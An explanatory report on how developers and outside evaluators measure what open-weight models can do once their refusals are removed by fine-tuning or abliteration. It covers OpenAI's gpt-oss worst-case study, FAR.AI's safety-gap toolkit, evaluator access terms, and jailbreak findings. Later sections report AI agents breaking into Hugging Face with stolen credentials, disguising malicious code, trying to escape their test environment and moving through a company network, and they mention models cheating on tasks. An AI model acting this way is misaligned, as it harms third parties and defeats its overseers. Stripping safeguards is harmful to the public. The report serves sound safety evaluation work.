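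## Tests of what a model can do once it no longer refuses

Developers can't count on an open-weight model's refusals to last, so they need to know what the model could do without them. Tests of the released version are a poor guide to that.

### How refusals hide ability

Most tests of dangerous capability count a refusal as a wrong answer. One test that OpenAI uses asks for long written answers about biological threats, and human experts score about 20% on it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure how much it knew. A version they trained to comply and to do better at biology outscored the experts.

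How much refusals distort a score depends on the test. Many biology tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol, and models rarely refuse them. The released gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests either. Removing refusals may change scores on such tests very little.

Evaluators of closed models face the same problem. SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same checkpoint (saved copy of the model), including an unreleased "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards in the model or the system around it. Using one checkpoint helps ensure that differences in scores come from the safeguards. For a closed model, such a variant gives an idea of what someone might obtain through a successful jailbreak. People can also train an open-weight model further, so a version that only stops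 refusing may be less capable than what they could make.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Researchers had been removing refusals from other people's models for years before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed them from gpt-oss before its release, using the company's best training methods, and the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework it later used for Inkling.

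The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker would be far more capable than someone who downloads an abliteration tool, and could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not build a model as good from scratch.

They made three altered versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and did not release any of them:

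- a helpful-only version, which they rewarded for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on the GPQA science questions;
- a biology version, which they also trained on specialist material and on using a web browser;
- a cybersecurity version, which they trained on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company chose biology (with chemistry) and cybersecurity because these were the areas where it thought fine-tuning might plausibly bring the model to "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI defines High as the ability to give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

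The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below High. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. They also tested three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

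### The biology results

The next table compares the biology version of gpt-oss with the other models on OpenAI's four tests.

| Test | Human expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
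| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 specialists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The biology version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered versions scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

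Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being better able to use the browser. Testing a helpful-only model without a browser would therefore have missed part of what an attacker could get. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model brought no further gain on the two tests where they tried it.

The comparison favored gpt-oss. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past the open-weight competitors' refusals, but they did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. With the same treatment, the competitors would probably have scored higher, so the comparison tended to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. For a developer deciding whether a release is safe, overestimating this is better than underestimating it. When the researchers made a more even comparison,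 using the released gpt-oss without a browser, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

The study also tested the effect of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining text by about half, so the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this cut, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two models did about equally well in biology. Halving some datasets evidently does much less than the strict filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers found the result reassuring in one respect, since it suggests an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing data back.

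### The cybersecurity results

Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a chain of steps. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of them without hints.

The helpful-only training couldn't help because there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The cybersecurity version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working, rather than from problems specific to hacking.

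The researchers tried several other ways of getting more out of the model, such as training it on successful solutions from a stronger model or having it choose between several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They then asked how much an attacker could gain simply by trying again, and fitted this formula to the results:

success rate after *k* attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

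Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how similar the attempts are. *α* is 1 if the attempts are independent and lower if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, in which case each retry adds less. Suppose *p* is 20% and the attacker makes ten attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 89% if *α* is 1, but only about 51% if *α* is 0.5.

For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% on the professional puzzles after an estimated 367 attempts. Someone using their own computers to search public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system would find it much harder.

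OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area, even after the fine-tuning.

### How newer models change the comparison

These results compare gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025. Even then, o3 was not the most worrying closed model in biology, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. Scoring below o3 was evidence that gpt-oss fell short of the High threshold, but newer open-weight models may reach it.

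Open-weight models have changed even more. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and other recent releases, and none of OpenAI's three open-weight competitors appeared among the coding results. As the models already in circulation get stronger, gpt-oss adds less to them. A new model can be much more capable than gpt-oss and still be no more dangerous than what people can already download, so a finding of "no significant advance" means something different in 2026 than it did in 2025.

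The cybersecurity result is probably the most out of date. gpt-oss was held back by its general weakness as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out long tasks. Developers have worked hard on that ability since. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating office tasks, rose from 5% for Inkling-Small to 46% for Inkling 2 Small. The models came out about three months apart. Scores on office tasks don't measure hacking, but a model that manages its time and tools well would avoid many of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw. Specialised training might then add much more than it did for gpt-oss.

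### Inkling and other releases in 2026

In July 2026, Thinking Machines used part of OpenAI's method to test helpful-only versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small. The tests covered what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The models gave no new uplift in these tests.

The company published no scores to support this. The Inkling and Inkling-Small model cards mention "refusal-suppressed variants" but list results only for the ordinary versions.

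| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals after the training | Close to 0% | Not given |
| Extra training on dangerous subjects | Biology and cybersecurity | None described |
| Models used for comparison | Named | "Existing open-weight models" |
| Scores without refusals | Published | Not published |
| Conclusion | Small possible increase in biology, none of note in cybersecurity | No new uplift |

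The company says that removing the refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability", but it gives no scores, and the result has several possible explanations. The models may have had little dangerous ability to reveal. The tests may have consisted mostly of questions that Inkling answers anyway, as OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did for gpt-oss. Or the fine-tuning may have left some refusals in place or damaged the models. Scores and refusal rates from before and after the fine-tuning would help readers choose between these explanations.

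Thinking Machines calls the work a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", but it describes only training the models to comply, which corresponds to the first of OpenAI's three versions. If the company did no more than that, it did not test the worst case, because an attacker willing to fine-tune Inkling to stop refusing could also fine-tune it on biology. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, but hardware with that much memory is well within the budget OpenAI assumed.

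The July finding can't be carried over to the second generation, because Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' general index, 18 points more than Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines launched it on November 5 as a closed model and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). It is unclear whether the company also repeated the helpful-only test. Outside testing can replace that test only if the testers get a version that doesn't refuse or can make one.

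Inkling 2 Mini followed on November 20. It has open weights and is small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) has a long section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, but none on what the model can do without refusals. A helpful-only test would be useful because many more people can run and alter the model, though a model of that size may also contain less information that is dangerous.

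No other developer of a major 2026 open-weight model appears to have published a test of this kind, though some may have run one privately. So for most of the models that Thinking Machines compared with its own in public benchmarks, outsiders have refusal scores and general ability scores, but no measurement from the developer of the model's dangerous abilities once it no longer refuses.

### How the gap grows with size

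Outsiders can run these tests once a model's weights are public. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published software for this in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* (2025). The software removes a model's refusals by fine-tuning or by suppressing refusal in its activations. It then tests the model's knowledge, its compliance with harmful requests and the quality of its writing. The writing test helps show whether removing refusals broke the model.

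FAR.AI multiplies two of these measurements to get what it calls effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. FAR.AI made these requests by rewriting the questions that a safety filter had marked as dangerous into open-ended ones. The safety gap is the difference between the model's effective dangerous capability before and after its refusals are removed.

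The gap can grow with model size even when refusals are equally easy to remove at every size. In an invented example, two models of different sizes each comply with 10% of dangerous requests before removal and 90% afterwards.

| | Accuracy | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Large model | 80% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Both models look almost equally safe at release. The large one has twice the gap because it knows twice as much.

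FAR.AI tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusals. Larger models were more accurate, and the models kept their knowledge after losing their refusals. They also complied with harmful requests far more often, so the gap in dangerous capability between the original and modified models widened with size. Fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers was enough to remove the refusals.

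The formula is rough. It assumes that a model that picks the right option in a multiple-choice test could also write a correct answer, which is harder. Guessing also inflates the result, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would get about 0.25 on a test with four options. The five models all came from a single family, and the two smallest belonged to a slightly later version (3.2 rather than 3.1), so the models differed in more than size.

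Size is a much worse guide across model generations. Inkling 2 Small is newer than Inkling and scores far higher on the general index, although it has 594 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion. A rule requiring helpful-only tests just for models above a certain size would miss many of those that most need them. FAR.AI's finding is better understood to mean that safe-looking behaviour at release becomes less informative as a model's knowledge grows.

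### Side effects of removing refusals

All these tests rely on the altered model being the same as the original except that it no longer refuses. If the alteration changes anything else, the test measures those changes too. Heavy abliteration badly damaged EdgeRunner's military model, and milder edits can have effects that tests of knowledge and reasoning don't detect.

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such effects in a task unrelated to refusal. He gave models the same written analysis of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and had them predict whether each share would rise or fall in the coming week. He repeated this for 18 weeks with five attempts at each prediction, for 5,400 decisions per model. Short-term share prices are nearly impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their tendencies more than their skill.

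He compared the official versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with abliterated versions made by a single outside developer. The official versions never refused the task, so any difference was a side effect of abliteration.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
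| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both edited models became more optimistic and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, although the change in Gemma was tiny. The edited Qwen model chose the shortest time horizon in about 55% of cases, down from about 95%. These changes don't seem to come from a general loss of ability, because the edited Qwen model followed the task's instructions as well as the original did. No version was good at predicting share prices.

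The optimism result is the most reliable because Fafuła specified that test in advance. A second prediction, about very low confidence, failed, and he chose the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data. The results cover just two models, one person's edits and one kind of decision, and they don't show that abliteration makes a model better or worse at anything dangerous. But when a capability test depends on judgement, such as deciding whether an attack is worth continuing, evaluators could mistake a change in optimism for a change in skill.

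The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded those results and reran the test with the correct file. In an earlier pilot, the original and edited models had been compressed with different tools, and the main finding disappeared once he compared uncompressed versions. Outside evaluators who download modified models could easily make either mistake.

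David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, show that a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. In a contained environment, they gave four models and less restricted versions of them 30 security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a small program or checking that a repair worked. Each version made 150 attempts, five per task.

The original Gemma 4 31B succeeded once (0.7%), while the less restricted version succeeded 21 times (14.0%). A smaller Gemma 4 model went from no successes to 16. One possible explanation is that the original models were already able to hack but refused to.

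But the larger Gemma had not visibly refused anything in either version. When David and Gervais gave the same models ordinary coding tasks, the less restricted Gemma versions did better on those too. They seem to have been better agents in this set-up, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. In the other two families, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from eight successes to three, and the edited Llama 3.1 couldn't use the tools in the required format. David and Gervais point out that someone who modifies a model may also change its compression or formatting, or give it training that affects more than refusals.

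Developers can avoid some of these problems because they know exactly how they made both versions of the model. They still need to test the altered version on harmless tasks, as OpenAI did with GPQA. If it does worse than the original on those tasks, its score on dangerous tasks is probably too low. If it does much better, something other than the removal of refusals has changed.

### Why the result is a lower bound

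Even a clean removal of refusals shows only what a model does when it tries to help with a request. People can often get more from the same model with better tools, more attempts or further training. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A test with little elicitation gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be much higher.

Suppose the company that makes Alder, the invented open-weight model, tests three versions of it on 1,000 questions about a dangerous subject. The company also wants to compare them with Rowan, another invented model, which people can already download.

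| Version | Refused | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder as released | 900 | 60 | 6% |
| Alder, helpful-only | 20 | 590 | 59% |
| Alder, specially trained and given a browser | 0 | 740 | 74% |
| Rowan, helpful-only | 0 | 650 | 65% |

Alder scored only 6% almost entirely because it refused to answer. It answered just 100 questions and got 60 of them right, an accuracy of 60%. Relying on that figure alone would be risky, because a model may refuse the most dangerous questions and answer the easiest. Removing the refusals adds 53 points to the score. Special training and the browser together add another 15, but the company can't tell from this table how much each contributed.

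If the company tested only the helpful-only version of Alder, it could report that the model scores 6 points below Rowan, which is already in circulation. The specially trained version scores 9 points above Rowan. Whether Alder passes the comparison therefore depends on how much effort the company puts into the test.

The 9-point lead isn't a fair comparison either, because nobody has given Rowan the same training. If special training would bring Rowan to 80%, Alder adds nothing on this test. OpenAI had this problem with its open-weight competitors, and Thinking Machines may have had it with Inkling. It would be fairest to give every model the same training, but Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity. The number of questions also matters. A 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance with 1,000 questions, but it easily could be with 100.

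Alder's 74% is also a lower bound. A better-funded team might reach 85%, and so might an ordinary one two years later, because people keep the weights and can apply better methods to the same model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's study could have fallen short in several ways. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents used basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by having agents divide up the work. They also did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. "Worst case" in the paper's title is therefore best read as the worst that a strong team could produce in 2025 with the methods it tried.

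A high test score can overstate how dangerous a model is. Answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than solving them at the bench, so a model that outscores experts on a written test might still give a novice little practical help. The test result is a lower bound on the score the model could reach, not on the harm someone could do with it. Estimating that harm would require trials with people.

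Developers can make the bound more informative by trying several methods and reporting what each one adds. If the score keeps rising with every new method, the true limit is probably well above the last result. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gave some reassurance because successive methods each added four points or less. Thinking Machines could offer similar evidence by publishing scores for its helpful-only versions alongside scores for a version of Inkling trained specifically for biology or cybersecurity.

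## What outside evaluators are shown and what they may publish

Thinking Machines published no scores for its helpful-only versions of Inkling, so readers must either trust its conclusion or find an outside evaluator who has checked it. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to what they check and for permission to publish what they find.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is what the public has. For a closed model, that is the service, where an evaluator can count refusals but can't easily tell the model's own refusals from blocks by the filters around it. For an open-weight model, it is the weights, which let anyone test all three claims without asking permission. Young used open weights to study how hard refusals are to remove, and FAR.AI's software measures what a model can do after they are removed.

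METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, also evaluates some models without their developers' help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "No company involvement". The drawback is that if outsiders find a serious problem in an open-weight model after downloading it, the developer can no longer take the model back.

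Early access lets evaluators test the finished model before release, usually through a service, and report weak refusals while the developer can still fix them, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But they can't find out how hard the refusals are to remove unless they also get the weights or can train the model further.

Thinking Machines proposes a stage before releasing open weights in which vetted outsiders fine-tune a model that the company still hosts. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, gives it the means to offer this. An evaluator could try to train the refusals away at that stage, and if this took only an afternoon, the company could still withhold the weights. The company also proposes to give vetted safety researchers access to the model's internals, which abliteration requires. It argues that people know how shallow refusals are only because researchers could study open weights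 directly.

A helpful-only version lets an evaluator test how dangerous the model is without its refusals. It is poor evidence of how hard the refusals were to remove, because the developer removed them, possibly with tools and data that nobody else has.

The deepest level of access includes private information about training and the model's raw reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide from users. This access can help evaluators judge whether other test results are valid. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, along with the final model and a "railfree" version. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered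 neither figure reliable. Scores from helpful-only models have the same weakness, because someone has to check how the model got its answers.

| What the evaluator has | Does the model refuse? | Are the refusals hard to remove? | Is it dangerous without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | Yes, but model and filters together | No, unless the service offers fine-tuning | Only what jailbreaks bring out |
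| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the evaluator's skill and budget |
| Early access through a service | Yes, in time to fix problems | No, unless it includes fine-tuning | Only what jailbreaks bring out |
| Helpful-only version | No | No | Yes |
| Training information and reasoning | Helps explain the result | Helps explain the result | Helps show whether the test was sound |

"Yes" in the table means only that the evaluator can test the claim. Evaluators who get early access to an open-weight model through a service, without the weights, can't try the edits that anyone will be able to make when the model is released a few weeks later.

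### Inkling's four testers

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, each to test a different subject.

| Tester | Subject | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's own rules for the model | Whether it refuses |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety | Whether it refuses and responds safely |
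| FAR.AI | Dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities | How dangerous it is, if refusals didn't get in the way |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model notices that it is in a test | None of the three directly |

The company summarised the findings of all four in one sentence. It wrote that they found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow, "or, where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

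The "or" makes the sentence hard to draw conclusions from, because the company did not say which testers reached a finding about capabilities and which reached one about safeguards, and the two findings support different claims. Inkling's safeguards could also be weak even if they are no weaker than other models', since some of those models did poorly on FORTRESS.

None of the four evaluators seems to have published its own account, so the public can read their findings only in the developer's words. Thinking Machines Lab discloses even less in the model card, where it mentions "external testing" and outside red-teaming over long conversations to find problems that emerge slowly, but doesn't name the testers or give any of their results.

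FAR.AI's role matters most for the claim that Inkling is not dangerous without its refusals. Its software shows that it knew how to test a model with the refusals removed. Thinking Machines described FAR.AI's job as "elicitation of dangerous dual-use capabilities", which could mean testing a helpful-only version of Inkling or wording requests to get past the ordinary version's refusals. If FAR.AI had only the ordinary version, refusals may have hidden some of what Inkling can do.

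The company also didn't disclose how much time the testers had, whether any of them received the weights, or whether their contracts let them publish. Naming the testers and their subjects still helps, because other researchers then know whom to ask. Since July, anyone with enough hardware has been able to repeat the work on the public weights, with the model's refusals intact or removed.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss study

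Much more is known about the outside review of gpt-oss, because one of the reviewers published its own account. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its plan for fine-tuning it into a worst-case version of the model. METR received an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of test runs (METR, 2025). The reviewers could also question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour.

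The early results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method, so METR was at that stage judging the method rather than gpt-oss. SecureBio later tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. OpenAI summarized the results in the model card, giving the scores and adding that this version remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

OpenAI required the review's recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, to involve eliciting more of the model's capabilities or adding tests, and to be achievable within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the attacker in the study, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the result for others to build on.

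METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes eight, while METR says OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent.

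Several of METR's urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using, so whether a model counted as High in biology could depend largely on this one. An early version of the test had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI corrected it, retested all the models, and added training data in which o3 had inserted errors into protocols. It also created a similar test from unpublished protocols, which models can't have seen in training.

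METR also asked for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, so that readers could tell whether the model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing. Without METR's request, the published study might have been much less useful for judging which abilities refusals had hidden.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations from the reviewers. One was to have the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it imperfectly represents real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

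The third is the most relevant to refusals. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to measure how far an open-weight model could make up for a closed model's refusals. Someone could get what help they can from a strong closed model and use gpt-oss for the rest, which might be more dangerous than either model's score suggests. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks anyway, so the calculation would have shown little about real malicious ones. That is a fair objection to running the calculation on those tests, but it leaves open how much an open-weight model could help with malicious tasks that closed models refuse.

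METR concluded that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them or explain how it had set them.

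This gap weakens the study's main conclusion. Readers know the expert scores on OpenAI's tests, but not how many of those scores a model must beat to count as High, or whether OpenAI set that rule before it saw the results. METR improved the measurement but could not check the threshold OpenAI used.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage discussed how OpenAI had responded to the recommendation about thresholds, and compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The only material cut therefore concerned the subject where METR was least satisfied, and readers can't learn what the comparison showed.

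### METR's terms in 2026

METR's access has since become much broader. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies also shared private information, such as how they use the models themselves. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a separate private report for each company. METR's announcement, as carried in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

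METR's report is about AI agents causing harm inside the companies that run them, so it doesn't test whether refusals are hard to remove. Some of its evidence about training consisted of statements by the companies, for example that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An evaluator who can't inspect the training has to take such statements largely on trust, and the same would be true of statements about how refusals were trained.

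For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review changed neither the post's conclusions nor its tone. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this right and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

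METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers will share more if they know their secrets are safe. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This probably limits how many colleagues can check their work.

Redactions do less harm when readers know what kind of material is missing. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR researcher Lucas Sato listed what had been cut: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic went further by showing METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its report on the risks of its models. METR (2025) commented publicly on the redactions, so readers who couldn't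 see the missing text could learn whether the omissions seemed reasonable to someone who had.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had originally planned to spend two days there at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August after they raised questions about the data, and for two more in mid-August after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. The number of transcripts available to them grew from about 285 to about 1,300, all with raw reasoning.

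OpenAI limited the investigation to seven agreed questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

One of the seven questions was whether any of the models were helpful-only, which OpenAI's phrase "reduced cyber refusals" had left unclear. The investigators answered that GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, was the publicly available model with its cyber classifiers switched off, not a helpful-only model. Their understanding was that the unreleased research model, which made up the other 95% or so, was not helpful-only either. In the next sentence of their report, they note that OpenAI redacted some context about how that model was trained and used.

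The outside investigation settled more than OpenAI's first statement had, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader still can't tell whether OpenAI gave the research model the usual refusal training, because a model can have weaker refusals than a commercial one without being helpful-only.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe what was missing, and the investigators state at the top of their report that they know of no other important redactions. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. After feedback from OpenAI, they also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", which is more than METR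 had accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also had far too much material to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis at first, so OpenAI gave the investigators a version without classifiers. They also used a "rail-free" version for part of the work.

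Wijk and colleagues discuss at length the problem with using a model to investigate an incident in which other copies of it took part. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and had to rely on the model for much of the rest.

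### The criticism and the reply

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes widespread questions about why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. Critics noted that OpenAI's agents had also tried to break out of their test environment earlier and had moved through the company's own network.

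Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI was forthcoming, answered their questions during a very busy period and gave them more data when asked. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

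The reply is fairly convincing about the facts the evaluators report. People trying to spare a company embarrassment would be unlikely to publish a long account of 700 agents attacking another company, or to explain in such detail why their own analysis might be wrong. The six days at OpenAI's offices are also less damning than they sound, because with more time there the evaluators would still have had to delegate most of the reading to a model.

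An investigator can be honest about the permitted questions and still leave the public with a misleading picture if the company has excluded the most revealing ones. Evaluators whose access depends on a company's goodwill also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR is open about this, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything. Readers who treat its reviews as audits give them a status that METR rejects. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may have a firmer basis, but they will cover only the largest developers.

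### Government evaluations

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money or publicity, but they still need developers' cooperation to test a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the public still had no idea whether the safeguards were good enough.

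OpenAI could fix GPT-5.5 for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models, which it had run on its own servers from downloaded weights. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with the same DeepSeek model.

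That evaluation, which needed no help from DeepSeek, is good evidence that R1-0528's refusals were weak against prompting. The evidence is old, because DeepSeek has released several models since then. The evaluation also doesn't measure how hard the refusals are to remove by changing the weights. The centre already had the weights, so it could have fine-tuned or abliterated the model and tested it again without DeepSeek's help.

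## Release decisions that rest on comparison with existing models

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to judge the risk before release. Some developers do this by estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already pose.

### The argument in steps

The argument for release usually runs like this:

1. People may remove the model's refusals, so the decision should not depend on them.
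2. Without its refusals, the model is no better at dangerous tasks than models people can already download.
3. Anyone who would misuse the new model could therefore misuse one of those instead.
4. So publishing the weights adds little risk.

Developers rarely state the third step, but it can fail even when the second is true, for example if the existing models are too large for most people to run. The conclusion also does not establish how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

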